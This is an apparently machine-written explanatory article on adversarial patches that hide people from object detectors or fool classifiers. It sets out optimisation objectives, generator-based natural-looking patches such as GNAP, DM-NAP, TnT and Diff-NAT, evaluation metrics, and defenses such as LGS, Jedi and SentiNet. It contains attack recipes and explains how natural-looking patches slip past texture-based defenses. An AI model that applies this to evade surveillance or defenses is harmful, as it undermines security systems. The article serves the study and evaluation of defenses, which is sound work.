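# Whether defenses against adversarial patches hold when the patch looks natural

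## What an adversarial patch is and how a defense is judged

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image, usually printable, whose pixels an optimisation procedure has chosen to make a computer-vision model give a wrong answer. The attacker puts it on an object or elsewhere in the scene and changes nothing else. Patches are a kind of adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to cause an error. Most adversarial examples change every pixel of a digital image by an amount too small for a person to notice. A patch changes a small area by as much as the attacker likes, which makes it conspicuous but also lets it survive printing and photographing. The usual test case is a person who wears or holds a patch to escape an automatic person detector. Some researchers treat this as a threat to security cameras, others as a way to protect privacy.

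Many defenses rely on patches being conspicuous. They search the image for something abnormal, such as noisy texture, and flag or remove it. Since 2021, attackers have used image generators to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures, for example of a dog. The question is whether these defenses still protect a model when the patch looks natural. If they do not, the next question is what certified defenses, whose guarantees hold whatever the patch looks like, can offer instead and with what drawbacks.

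### Fooling a classifier and hiding from a detector

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the printable patch that works in any scene in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). The patch attacks image classifiers, models that give one label to a whole picture. VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled their photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the patch on the table as a sticker, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence.

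Brown and colleagues attribute this to classification tasks allowing only one correct label for a photograph that may contain several things. The network therefore learns to pick out the most salient item, and the sticker is more salient to it than any real object. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in at random places, had far less effect. Patches that they pulled towards a tie-dye pattern during optimisation, to disguise them, kept much of their power, so the idea of an innocent-looking patch dates back to the first work on adversarial patches.

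An object detector instead outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to make a detector report a toaster and leave its other boxes unchanged. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains why making a person disappear is harder. A detector scores hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box and discards the others that overlap it. If a patch lowers the score of only one candidate, the next best takes its place, so the patch has to lower all the scores at once.

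Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) showed in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* that a patch can hide a person from a detector, even though people vary far more, in clothing and pose, than the stop signs used in earlier work. Their patch was a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body. Researchers call this a hiding attack. An appearing attack instead makes a detector report an object that is not there.

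### The objective behind most patches

Most patch attacks on detectors solve a version of one optimisation problem. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, use, it reads:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,L\big(f(A(x,\delta,t))\big)\,\big]+\lambda\,TV(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $x$ a photograph, $t$ a random transformation such as a small rotation or a change of brightness, $A$ the operation that pastes the transformed patch into the photograph, and $f$ the detector. The loss $L$ measures the detector's remaining confidence that the object is there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over photographs and transformations. Averaging over photographs produces a universal patch, one that works on many scenes. Averaging over transformations helps the patch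 keep working with real cameras and viewing angles, a technique that *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced as Expectation Over Transformation.

The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Total variation is high for a noisy patch and low for a smooth one, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness matters relative to attack strength. Some defenses look for the sharp colour changes that this penalty already discourages.

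The attacker refines the patch in a loop. Thys and colleagues first ran the detector YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians to find the people, then pasted the current patch onto each person with a random rotation of up to 20 degrees, random scaling, noise and brightness changes. They ran the detector again and computed how to change each pixel of the patch to lower the detector's remaining confidence. They kept the detector's weights fixed.

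The choice of $L$ strongly affects how well a patch works. YOLOv2 gives every candidate box an objectness score, for whether it contains an object, and a class score, for whether that object is a person. When Thys and colleagues minimised objectness alone, the detector still found 26.46% of the people it had found before. When they minimised the class score alone, it found 77.58%, partly because it tended to assign the person to another class. One patch from the combined objective looked like a teddy bear, and the detector detected it as one. Wu and colleagues instead penalised every candidate box that scored above a margin, so boxes already well below the detection threshold did not affect the optimisation.

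### Threat models

A threat model specifies the allowed size, shape, number and position of the patches, and what the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which the loop above needs. An attacker without that access can train a patch on one detector and use it on another. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a patch trained on YOLOv2 did slightly more damage to one version of the detector Faster R-CNN than a patch trained on that version itself. Patches trained on Faster R-CNN transferred poorly to the YOLO detectors.

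An empirical defense is supported by tests against particular attacks. A certified defense comes with a proof that, for certain inputs, no patch within the threat model can change the model's answer. The proof does not cover patches outside the threat model's limits, such as those larger than the assumed size. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the patch against the model and its defense together.

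### Average precision and attack success rate

Papers report damage to a detector in two main ways, both based on intersection over union, which is the area that a predicted box and the true box share divided by the total area they cover together. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) explain in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that a box usually counts as correct if this ratio passes a threshold, typically 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes, and AP@0.5 is AP with an overlap threshold of 0.5.

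Take an invented test set with five people, all wearing patches. The detector returns four boxes:

| Confidence | Overlap with a person | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.7 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.3 (only the legs of the fourth person) | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

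Each correct box adds 0.2 of recall at the precision reached there, so AP@0.5 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, which papers often print as 55. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of people the patch hides at a fixed confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector has no correct box for two of the five people, so ASR is 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the third correct box and increases ASR to 60%, although the patch and AP are unchanged.

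Papers also define success differently. Wu and colleagues counted a full success only when no box appeared on the person, and a partial success when a box covered less than half of the person. By this definition, the patch in the example fully hides one person at the 0.5 threshold, a success rate of 20%, and has one partial success. Wu and colleagues also found that when the detector detected people in adversarial clothing, it tended to draw several fragmentary boxes on them, which lowers AP without raising the success rate.

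### Why a control patch is necessary

Any patch on a person hides part of them, so a detector may miss the person even if the patch was not optimised to fool it. To separate the effect of optimisation from that of hiding part of the person, researchers test a control patch of the same size in the same place. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) ran such controls in *Diffusion to Confusion*, which studied natural-looking patches made with a text-to-image generator. They used each detector's own predictions on unpatched images as the correct labels, which set its clean mean average precision (mAP) to 100. Averaged over nine detectors, mAP fell to 72.78 with squares of random noise and to 66.21 with a generated picture that had not yet been optimised against any detector.

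Their strongest patch by that average, trained against all nine detectors together, lowered it to 32.35. An ordinary picture, without any attack, therefore caused about half of the total fall. The picture also did more damage than noise on every detector except YOLOv7-tiny, so noise alone is too weak a control for a natural-looking patch.

The effect of occlusion varies widely between set-ups. *Eigenpatches* (2023) reports that plain grey patches in eleven shades left detection about the same.

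| Source and measure | No patch | Noise or grey | Ordinary picture | Trained patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, recall, YOLOv2 | 100 | 87.14 (noise) | – | 26.46 |
| Wu and colleagues, AP, YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 52 (noise), 48 (grey) | 43.4 (crop of a Seurat painting) | 10.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, mAP, nine detectors | 100 | 72.78 (noise) | 66.21 (generated) | 32.35 |
| *Eigenpatches*, mAP@0.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 (grey) | – | 0.46 |

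The rows are not comparable with one another because the data, patch sizes and reference labels differ, but within each row the trained patch has a much larger effect than the control. As a further check, Wu and colleagues held a printed poster of their best patch upside down. It worked poorly, which suggests that the pattern exploits something specific in the detector and that a texture of similar colour and scale would not work as well.

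Subtracting the control's damage from the patch's damage can mislead when the control already hides many people, because the patch then has few left to hide. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) therefore counts an attack only on images where the model still finds the person behind a matching grey square. If a grey square in the invented example already hid the fifth person, the patch would hide one of the remaining four, giving a conditional success rate of 25%, compared with the plain rate of 40%. Across the eleven models attacked, with patches pasted in digitally, the conditional rate ranged from 9.2% to 78.3%.

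The grey control also shows the most AP that a defense can recover by blanking out the patch, because painting the region grey gives the detector the same image as in the control. In the YOLOv2 test of Wu and colleagues, perfect removal would bring AP back to about 48, compared with 63.6 on clean images.

### Four tests that a defense can pass or fail separately

Papers on patch defenses often report one number and draw a general conclusion from it. At least four different things are at stake.

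One way to judge a defense is by whether it finds the patch. The obvious measure is the overlap between the region the defense marks and the region the patch covers. Zheng and colleagues tested eleven defenses against thirteen attacks and found that NAPGuard, a network trained to detect patches, was clearly the best at finding them.

A defense can also be judged by whether the model detects the person again after the defense has acted, measured by average precision (AP) or attack success rate (ASR). NutNet, which uses a generative model, was only average at locating patches in the same benchmark, yet it left attackers the lowest success rate. A defense may cover just enough of a patch to break its effect. It may also find the patch but cover the wearer as well, as happened when Zheng and colleagues tested PAD, a segmentation defense, on camera images and it mistook people for patches. The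 two leading defenses in the benchmark had similar mean AP, however, with 76.53 for NutNet and 75.94 for NAPGuard, compared with 30.74 without a defense. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that a defense can work without locating patches precisely than that precise location doesn't help.

**A defense should preserve accuracy on clean images.** Most images that a deployed system processes contain no patch, so a defense that blanks out harmless regions causes errors even when there is no attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defenses, recommends reporting accuracy without an attack partly for this reason. Natural-looking patches make the problem worse, because a rule broad enough to flag an adversarial picture of a dog on a T-shirt is likely to flag harmless pictures of dogs on T-shirts too.

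**Does the defense hold against an attacker who knows how it works?** Under the same checklist, the attacker should have access to the full end-to-end defense, and the result counts as an upper bound on robustness because a stronger attack may exist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose evaluations had already included attempts at adaptive attacks. They concluded that each defense needs an attack tuned to it by hand.

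A natural-looking patch may have been designed only to escape people's notice, without being optimised against any defense, so it is not necessarily an adaptive attack. When such a patch evades a defense trained on noisy patches, the defense has failed on a kind of input it was not built for, and an attacker who also optimised against it could do at least as well.

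## How image generators are used to make natural-looking patches

An attacker who optimises a patch pixel by pixel can give each pixel any colour, and the usual objective doesn't favour recognisable images. The result tends to be a pattern of bright, saturated colours with no clear subject. To avoid this, attackers produce the patch with a pretrained image generator and search only over the generator's inputs.

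### Searching a generator's inputs instead of pixels

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, which turns a short list of random numbers into an image. The generator learns to do this by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, froze the weights of such a generator and optimised the list of numbers, called the latent code. Their patches are known as GNAP. If $G$ is the generator and $z$ the latent code, the patch is $G(z)$, and the objective from the previous section becomes:

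$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,L\big(f(A(x,G(z),t))\big)\,\big]+\lambda\,TV(G(z)),\qquad |z_i|\le\tau$$

The detector, the pasting step and the smoothness term are the same as before, but the attacker now adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels, and the generator turns $z$ into the patch. With BigGAN, one of the generators Hu and colleagues used, $z$ has 120 entries, while a patch of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values. The attacker can no longer change one pixel without changing others, and cannot produce most combinations of pixels.

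Making a patch with an image generator removes much of what a defender might have looked for. Fine noise, clashing colours and the lack of a recognisable subject mostly disappear, because the generator rarely produced such images in training. The subject is no clue either, since Hu and colleagues made patches showing dogs, penguins, peacocks and, with a different generator, anime faces. The patch still has to lower the detector's confidence and cover enough of the person, so its effect on the model and its size remain possible clues.

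The limit $\tau$ controls how far the attacker's code may be from the codes used to train the generator. Nearly all entries of a training code lie between −4 and 4, and codes far from zero can give unrealistic images. Hu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 50 in most of their experiments, so the limit probably did little to keep those patches realistic.

Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022) used a similar search against image classifiers in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*. They trained a GAN on only 945 flower pictures from the web and searched its latent space for a flower that would make a classifier assign any photograph to a class of their choosing. They also cut away the background, so the patch is shaped like a flower rather than a square. The search used 100 photographs, and the flowers it found succeeded on 94% to 95% of the 50,000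 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for each of three classifiers.

An ordinary flower does not have this effect. With randomly chosen flower pictures as patches, the classifier was wrong on 30.49% of 1,000 images, compared with 21.1% with no patch. The adversarial flower differs from a harmless one in details that affect the classifier but that a person has no reason to notice. Keeping the generator's weights fixed keeps the patch looking like a flower. When Doan and colleagues let the optimisation change the weights as well, the patches were stronger but no longer looked natural.

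### Diffusion models and control over the picture

GANs have largely given way to diffusion models, networks that generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. A text description, or prompt, can steer the process. Lin and colleagues used a diffusion model to make the patches known as DM-NAP. In each round they add noise to the current patch $x_0$, which gives

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

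where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The model then removes the noise under a fixed description, such as that of a dog. Lin and colleagues paste the result into photographs and adjust the patch to lower the detector's confidence.

With little noise, the patches resembled GNAP, but with a lot of noise the model drew attractive pictures that did not serve the attack objective. Removing the text during the optimisation made the patch look less natural and barely strengthened the attack, as the detector YOLOv4-tiny kept an mAP of 8.21 without the text and 8.45 with it.

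Later methods let the attacker choose the picture more freely. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) starts from a picture the attacker chooses and finds a latent code from which the diffusion model redraws it almost exactly. It then alters the code within a fixed limit so that the subject stays recognisable. A mask confines the patch to the subject's outline, so a defender cannot count on a square border here either. However, the irregular outline makes the patch less effective. At equal area, patches of random noise hid people from YOLOv4-tiny 26.9% of the time when square and 20.7% when irregular.

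*Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) alternates between optimising the latent code and optimising the class word in the prompt, which is initially "dog". The patch can therefore start as a dog and end as another animal, so learning to distrust patches that look like dogs would help a defender little.

### What naturalness costs the attacker

Lin and colleagues measured how much a natural look weakens a patch against YOLOv2, where mAP is 100 without a patch. The unconstrained patch of Thys and colleagues lowered mAP to 2.68. The natural-looking patch of Lin and colleagues lowered it to 11.62, so it did most of the damage that the unconstrained one did. A generated picture without any optimisation lowered it to 62.74. Hu and colleagues found a similar difference, with 12.06 for GNAP and 2.13 for the patch of Thys and colleagues.

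Hu and colleagues consider the trade-off between natural appearance and attack strength inevitable. They argue that a detector trained on many photographs has learned to ignore most distortions that occur naturally, so a patch that resembles ordinary pictures has fewer weaknesses to exploit. In their test of five patches, those that ten people ranked as less natural lowered mAP more. Yan and colleagues instead attribute the trade-off to a narrow search, since a method that can draw only dogs explores a small part of the range of natural pictures. If they are right, a wider search should recover the lost strength.

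On YOLOv2, the Diff-NAT patch lowered average precision to 4.37, compared with 9.70 for the best earlier natural-looking patch in Yan and colleagues' comparison. They did not include an unconstrained patch, but other papers' results on the same test photographs allow a rough comparison. All four patches below were optimised against YOLOv2. The last column is the average over YOLOv3, YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv4, YOLOv4-tiny and Faster R-CNN, calculated from the published results.

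| Patch | mAP on YOLOv2 | Average mAP on five other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, unconstrained | 2.68 | 17.4 |
| GNAP | 12.06 | 40.7 |
| DM-NAP | 11.62 | 41.9 |
| Diff-NAT | 4.37 | 33.9 |

The gap between natural-looking and unconstrained patches has shrunk from about nine points to under two against the detector that the attacker optimised for. It remains large against other detectors, which keep about twice as much precision under Diff-NAT as under the unconstrained patch. Requiring a patch to look natural therefore weakens the attack most when the attacker does not have the target model.

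The evidence for a wider search is also weaker than the YOLOv2 result suggests. In a test on YOLOv3, Yan and colleagues lowered the detector's average precision to 22.87 with the full method, but only to 56.53 when they kept the word "dog" fixed. Doubling the width and height of the patch image while keeping "dog" fixed lowered it to 24.24, nearly the same as the full method. At that size, a prompt about a cat gave 53.88 and one about a sunflower field gave 60.11. The search over words may help mainly by keeping the attacker from choosing a poor subject.

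Some results for rival methods also differ between papers. For patches optimised against and tested on YOLOv4-tiny, Yan and colleagues report 9.64 for their Diff-NAT, 23.70 for GNAP and 23.15 for DM-NAP. The original papers gave 8.67 for GNAP and 8.45 for DM-NAP, which would put both slightly ahead of Diff-NAT.

In the abstract of the 2025 workshop version, Wang and colleagues describe BadPatch's attack performance as comparable to that of the best patches that do not look natural. On YOLOv4-tiny, BadPatch hid people 79.1% of the time, compared with 78.9% for GNAP and 69.0% for Thys and colleagues' patch. The comparison with Thys and colleagues' patch favours BadPatch, because that patch was optimised against YOLOv2, while BadPatch and GNAP were optimised against YOLOv4-tiny.

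T-SEA, an unconstrained attack built to transfer between models, is a fairer comparison because its patch was also optimised against YOLOv4-tiny. BadPatch did better than T-SEA on seven of the eleven detectors tested and worse on four. It did much worse on two recent detectors, hiding people from YOLOv10s 27.8% of the time compared with T-SEA's 61.1%, and from YOLOv12s 21.0% of the time compared with 62.1%.

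BadPatch also shows the trade-off within a single method. When Wang and colleagues ran the optimisation a second time on its own output, the success rate on YOLOv4-tiny rose from 75.5% to 79.1%, but the similarity between the patch and a text description of the original picture, measured by the image-and-text model CLIP, fell from 77.6% to 69.4%.

Doan and colleagues' flower patches needed to cover about 10% of the image to work well, while their patches without the naturalness constraint worked at 2%. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, a square patch would be about 71 pixels wide at 10% and 32 pixels wide at 2%. A larger patch is easier to notice, but it is also more likely to exceed the size that a certified defense assumes.

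Natural-looking patches also work when printed, though less reliably. Hu and colleagues filmed a person in a T-shirt with a GNAP patch beside a person in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt. It detected the person wearing the patch in 23.80% of cases in a laboratory and 44.33% on a balcony. In digital tests that combined rotation, blur, creases and other changes, mAP was 60.44 even with a patch optimised for those changes. Hu and colleagues suspect that the GAN's latent space is too limited to contain a patch that withstands all of them.

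### How natural people find the patches

Lin and colleagues asked 114 people to mark each picture as natural or unnatural. The share who chose "natural" was 2.63% for the patch by Thys and colleagues, 14.03% for GNAP, 69.29% for DM-NAP and 99.99% for a real photograph. The first three figures correspond to 3, 16 and 79 people, which suggests that each score comes from a single image. The last should presumably be 100%, since 99.99% is impossible with 114 people.

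Hu and colleagues and Doan and colleagues ran similar surveys. The scores below are percentages of people who judged a picture natural.

| Survey | Patches made without a generator | Generated patches | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, two groups of 24 | 8.3 (Thys and colleagues), 50.0 (Wu and colleagues) | 66.7, 75.0 and 62.5 (GNAP) | 100.0 |
| Lin and colleagues, 114 people | 2.63 (Thys and colleagues) | 14.03 (GNAP), 69.29 (DM-NAP) | 99.99 |
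| Doan and colleagues, two groups of 250 | 12.0 (Brown and colleagues) | 90.0 and 89.6 (TnT flowers) | 97.2 |

GNAP scored between 62.5% and 75.0% in its own developers' survey and 14.03% in the one by Lin and colleagues. The two surveys may have shown different patches, and Lin and colleagues first showed people examples of what they meant by natural. Ratings depend heavily on the pictures and instructions people are given. The surveys are good evidence that generated patches look more natural than older ones, but weak evidence of how natural any one method's patches look. The developers of each attack also ran the survey that compared it with its rivals.

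The vote in *Diff-NAT* is harder still to interpret. Yan and colleagues asked 45 people to pick the four most natural patches, and their best patch got 75.56% of the possible votes, with 37.78% for the runners-up. This doesn't show that the patch looks more natural than DM-NAP's, which scored 69.29%, because a patch can win such a vote just by looking less odd than the others. The choices included no real photographs, so the vote also cannot show whether the patches look as natural as real pictures.

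All of these surveys concern pictures on their own, whereas a guard watching a camera feed sees the patch in its surroundings. Doan and colleagues point out that a flower may look out of place in some scenes.

### What the patches are not optimised for

The generator keeps these patches close to ordinary pictures, while the loss pushes them to make the model fail. None of the five methods includes a defense in its loss. The loss is the detector's confidence that a person is present or, for the flowers, the classifier's error, in some cases with a smoothness term added. When Lin and colleagues tested DM-NAP against SAC, a network trained to segment patches and remove them, they used the patch they had already optimised against YOLOv2 alone.

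So none of the five is an adaptive attack, and a defense that catches every GNAP or DM-NAP patch has stopped only an attacker who did not try to evade it. The same latent space may contain other natural-looking pictures that fool both the detector and the defense, but these methods did not search for them.

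## Defenses that look for sharp texture, high entropy or salient regions

Some defenses use a fixed, hand-written rule about how a patch differs from the rest of an image. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) and Jedi look in the pixels for sharp texture or a wide spread of pixel values. SentiNet, Jujutsu and Z-Mask instead examine a region's effect on the model, for example whether the region determines the model's answer.

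A patch made to look natural with an image generator still has to make the model fail. If it is universal, it has to override the rest of the scene in photographs the attacker has never seen, whatever it depicts. If this argument is right, a natural look should defeat LGS and Jedi but not SentiNet, Jujutsu and Z-Mask. The argument is stronger for classifiers than for person detectors, the target of most natural-looking patches.

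### Damping sharp texture

The patches that Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, set out to stop concentrate rapid colour changes in one place. LGS measures how fast the colour changes at each pixel of the image $x$, in the horizontal direction $a$ and the vertical direction $b$:

$$\lVert\nabla x(a,b)\rVert=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}$$

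It rescales these values so that the weakest in the image is 0 and the strongest is 1. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, keeps the values in blocks whose average exceeds 0.1 and sets the others to zero. The result is a map $\bar g$, which LGS uses to darken the image:

$$T(x)=x\odot(1-\lambda\,\bar g(x))$$

Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $\lambda$ sets the strength, and LGS limits $\lambda\bar g$ to between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=2.3$, a pixel with $\bar g=0.3$ keeps 31% of its brightness, and any pixel with $\bar g$ above about 0.43 turns black. LGS therefore erases a patch's edges and fine noise but leaves its flat areas almost unchanged.

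Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on the Inception v3 classifier, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attack, LaVAN, optimises a small noisy square for each image, and they placed the square near the image's border. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Defense | No patch | Patch on 2% of image | Patch on 3% | Patch on 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61 | 11.00 | 2.79 | 0.78 |
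| LGS, $\lambda=1.5$ | 72.72 | 67.68 | 64.13 | 55.67 |
| LGS, $\lambda=2.3$ | 71.05 | 70.90 | 69.84 | 69.37 |

Stronger damping lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.6 points and nearly cancelled the attack. LGS also restored the right answer on 90.5% of 1,000 images that the classifier had all got wrong because of Brown and colleagues' toaster patch, which covered about 10% of each image.

All of these patches were noisy. Naseer and colleagues argued that an attacker with unlimited freedom can beat any defense, but only by moving the image away from natural images, which makes the attack easier to detect. An attacker who makes patches with an image generator largely avoids that drawback. The fur of a printed dog has edges much like those of a real dog's fur, so a threshold low enough to damp the printed fur would probably damp real fur too.

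In the paper that introduced NAPGuard, a trained patch detector, LGS scored poorly on natural-looking patches. This does not show that their natural look was the cause, because LGS did slightly worse on conspicuous ones. Its AP@0.5, which measures how well it located patches, was 4.09 out of 100 on GNAP and 6.38 on DM-NAP, compared with 2.95 on the conspicuous patches of the unconstrained attack T-SEA.

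The measure may explain much of the failure. LGS outputs a darkened image without boxes, and it selects blocks wherever there are edges. A box drawn around those blocks may overlap the patch by less than half, even if the darkening has weakened the attack. Isolating the effect of a natural look would require comparing the protected model's accuracy on noisy and natural-looking patches of the same size.

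### Measuring entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, use entropy as their signal instead of sharpness. If $p_i$ is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value $i$, the entropy of the window is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a window ranges from 0 bits, when every pixel has the same grey level, to 8 bits, when all 256 grey levels are equally common.

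Entropy depends on the pixel values in a window but not on their arrangement. For example, if a window of 16 by 16 pixels contains each of the 256 grey levels once, its entropy is 8 bits in any arrangement. If the levels run in order, row by row, a pixel differs from its neighbour by 1 level across and 16 levels down, whereas neighbours differ by about 86 levels on average if the same pixels are in random order. LGS would react much more strongly to the shuffled window. A smooth picture with many colours could therefore escape LGS and still have high entropy.

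The pseudocode in *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on detecting several patches in one image, turns Jedi into an alarm:

1. Compute an entropy map of the image and set a threshold using the entropy of clean images.
2. Discard everything below the threshold and pass the rest through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which outputs a cleaned-up map of the suspected patch.
3. Fill in the suspected region so that it matches its surroundings.
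4. Run the model on the original and the repaired image, and report an attack if the two answers differ.

When used to detect attacks, Jedi finds high-entropy regions and raises an alarm only if covering them changes the model's answer. A harmless high-entropy poster therefore causes no alarm if covering it leaves the answer unchanged.

Tarchoun and colleagues designed Jedi with natural-looking patches in mind, and claim that it still detects realistic patches even when attackers have adapted them and they fool other defenses. For this to hold in general, natural-looking patches must have higher entropy than most of the scene around them. That is plausible, since a whole picture shrunk to fit on a T-shirt packs many colours into a small area, but a harmless picture printed on a T-shirt does the same. Looking for high entropy may therefore work better than looking for sharp texture when patches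 look natural, but still be poor at distinguishing adversarial pictures from ordinary ones.

### Pasting the suspect region onto other images

A defense could locate a patch by its effect on the model and erase whichever region most influenced the answer, but in a clean image that region is usually the object itself. Naseer and colleagues tested an earlier defense of this kind, digital watermarking. It kept accuracy at 67.70% against the smallest LaVAN patch but lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.61% to 52.77%.

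Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, add a test that separates the patch from the object. If a region is a universal patch, it should carry its label with it to other photographs. SentiNet works in five steps:

1. It uses Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a classifier's answer, to find the regions that support the reported class.
2. It cuts the image into segments, runs the model on each one and notes the two most confident other classes. It then subtracts the regions that support those classes, because the first map often covers the real object as well.
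3. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them the model now assigns to the suspect class.
4. It repeats the pasting with the region's content replaced by random noise and records the model's average confidence.
5. It raises an alarm if the region changes many answers while the noise leaves confidence high, compared with a boundary fitted to clean images only.

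The noise serves as a control, like the control patch in a test of an attack. A large harmless region can change the model's answer by covering the object, but noise of the same shape would then lower the model's confidence too.

For step 1, Grad-CAM uses the network's last feature maps $A^k$, which are coarse grids showing where in the image the network responds to each learned pattern $k$. It weights each map by its average influence on the score $y^c$ of class $c$ and keeps only the positive part of the sum:

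$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. SentiNet keeps the cells whose value is at least 15% of the largest. Neither formula uses colour or texture directly, so a picture of a flower and a patch of noise produce equally strong maps if they influence the score equally.

Chou and colleagues pasted Brown and colleagues' toaster patch over about a quarter of each of 400 ImageNet images. The patch fooled the classifier VGG16 on 338 of them, and SentiNet detected 333 of those (98.5%). SentiNet raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. In a video of a banana beside a printed patch, it detected the patch in 93.7% of frames and raised false alarms in 9.8% of the frames without a patch.

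Another of their tests came closer to a natural-looking patch. An attacker had secretly trained a road-sign detector to classify a stop sign with a yellow flower on it as a warning sign. The flower fooled the detector on 134 of 145 images. SentiNet detected 114 of these, or 85.0%, with false alarms on 13.1% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to this detector's coarser feature maps, which made the cut-out region less precise. The test shows that SentiNet can catch an object that looks harmless, but the result does not carry over directly to a patch found with an image generator, because the attacker had tampered with the model in training and the flower itself was not optimised.

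Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, simplify the test to a single pasting. Jujutsu measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score $F(x)_j$ of the reported class $j$. These values fluctuate, so it averages them over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\hat M_j(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}M_j(x+\epsilon_m),\qquad M_j(x)=\frac{\partial F(x)_j}{\partial x}$$

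Jujutsu averages each pixel's influence value with those of its neighbours, so that one influential pixel on a real object does not outweigh a patch whose influence is concentrated across a region. It draws a box around the highest averaged value, cuts the box out and pastes it onto another image, over the area that matters least to that image's label. If both images get the same label, Jujutsu treats the cut-out as a patch.

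The position matters because a cut-out from a clean image can also transfer that image's label if it covers the object in the new image. In one example, Chen and colleagues pasted part of a clean photograph at a random place on another image, and the model labelled both the photograph and the resulting image "sloth bear". Pasting the cut-out at the least important place removed the false alarm.

Jujutsu also tries to recover the correct label by using a GAN to fill in the patch region. In one example, masking the patch changed the label from "toaster" to "monitor", while filling in the region gave the correct label, "drumstick".

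### Over-activated features

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2023), in *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, look for a patch's effect inside the network. Their defense, Z-Mask, examines activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute from the image, in both shallow and deep layers. It relies on Z-scores, which express how unusual a value is. For an activation $a$ with a normal mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is:

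$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Z-Mask scores each activation by how many standard deviations it lies above its mean. It then applies several thresholds to combine the regions with unusually high scores, and masks the corresponding part of the image. Rossolini and colleagues tested it with digital and printed patches on object detectors and on segmentation networks, which label every pixel. They report better detection than earlier methods.

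Z-Mask assumes that a successful patch causes extreme activations, which is a stronger assumption than SentiNet or Jujutsu makes. A natural-looking patch might change the model's answer by shifting many features moderately, each within the range that ordinary pictures produce. In the abstract of *Jedi*, Tarchoun and colleagues say that realistic patches made with GANs have compromised defenses based on feature analysis as well as those based on pixel gradients. If so, examining a model's internal features is not enough to make a defense hold against natural-looking patches.

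### Whether a patch can be universal without being salient

Chou and colleagues claim that an attacker can escape SentiNet only by lowering the patch's saliency so far that the patch no longer works on most images. To test this, they optimised patches both to fool VGG16 and to shrink the Grad-CAM region. They varied the weight between the two goals, made 40 patches at each setting, and pasted each patch onto 100 images. A patch counted as hidden if the Grad-CAM region overlapped it by less than half.

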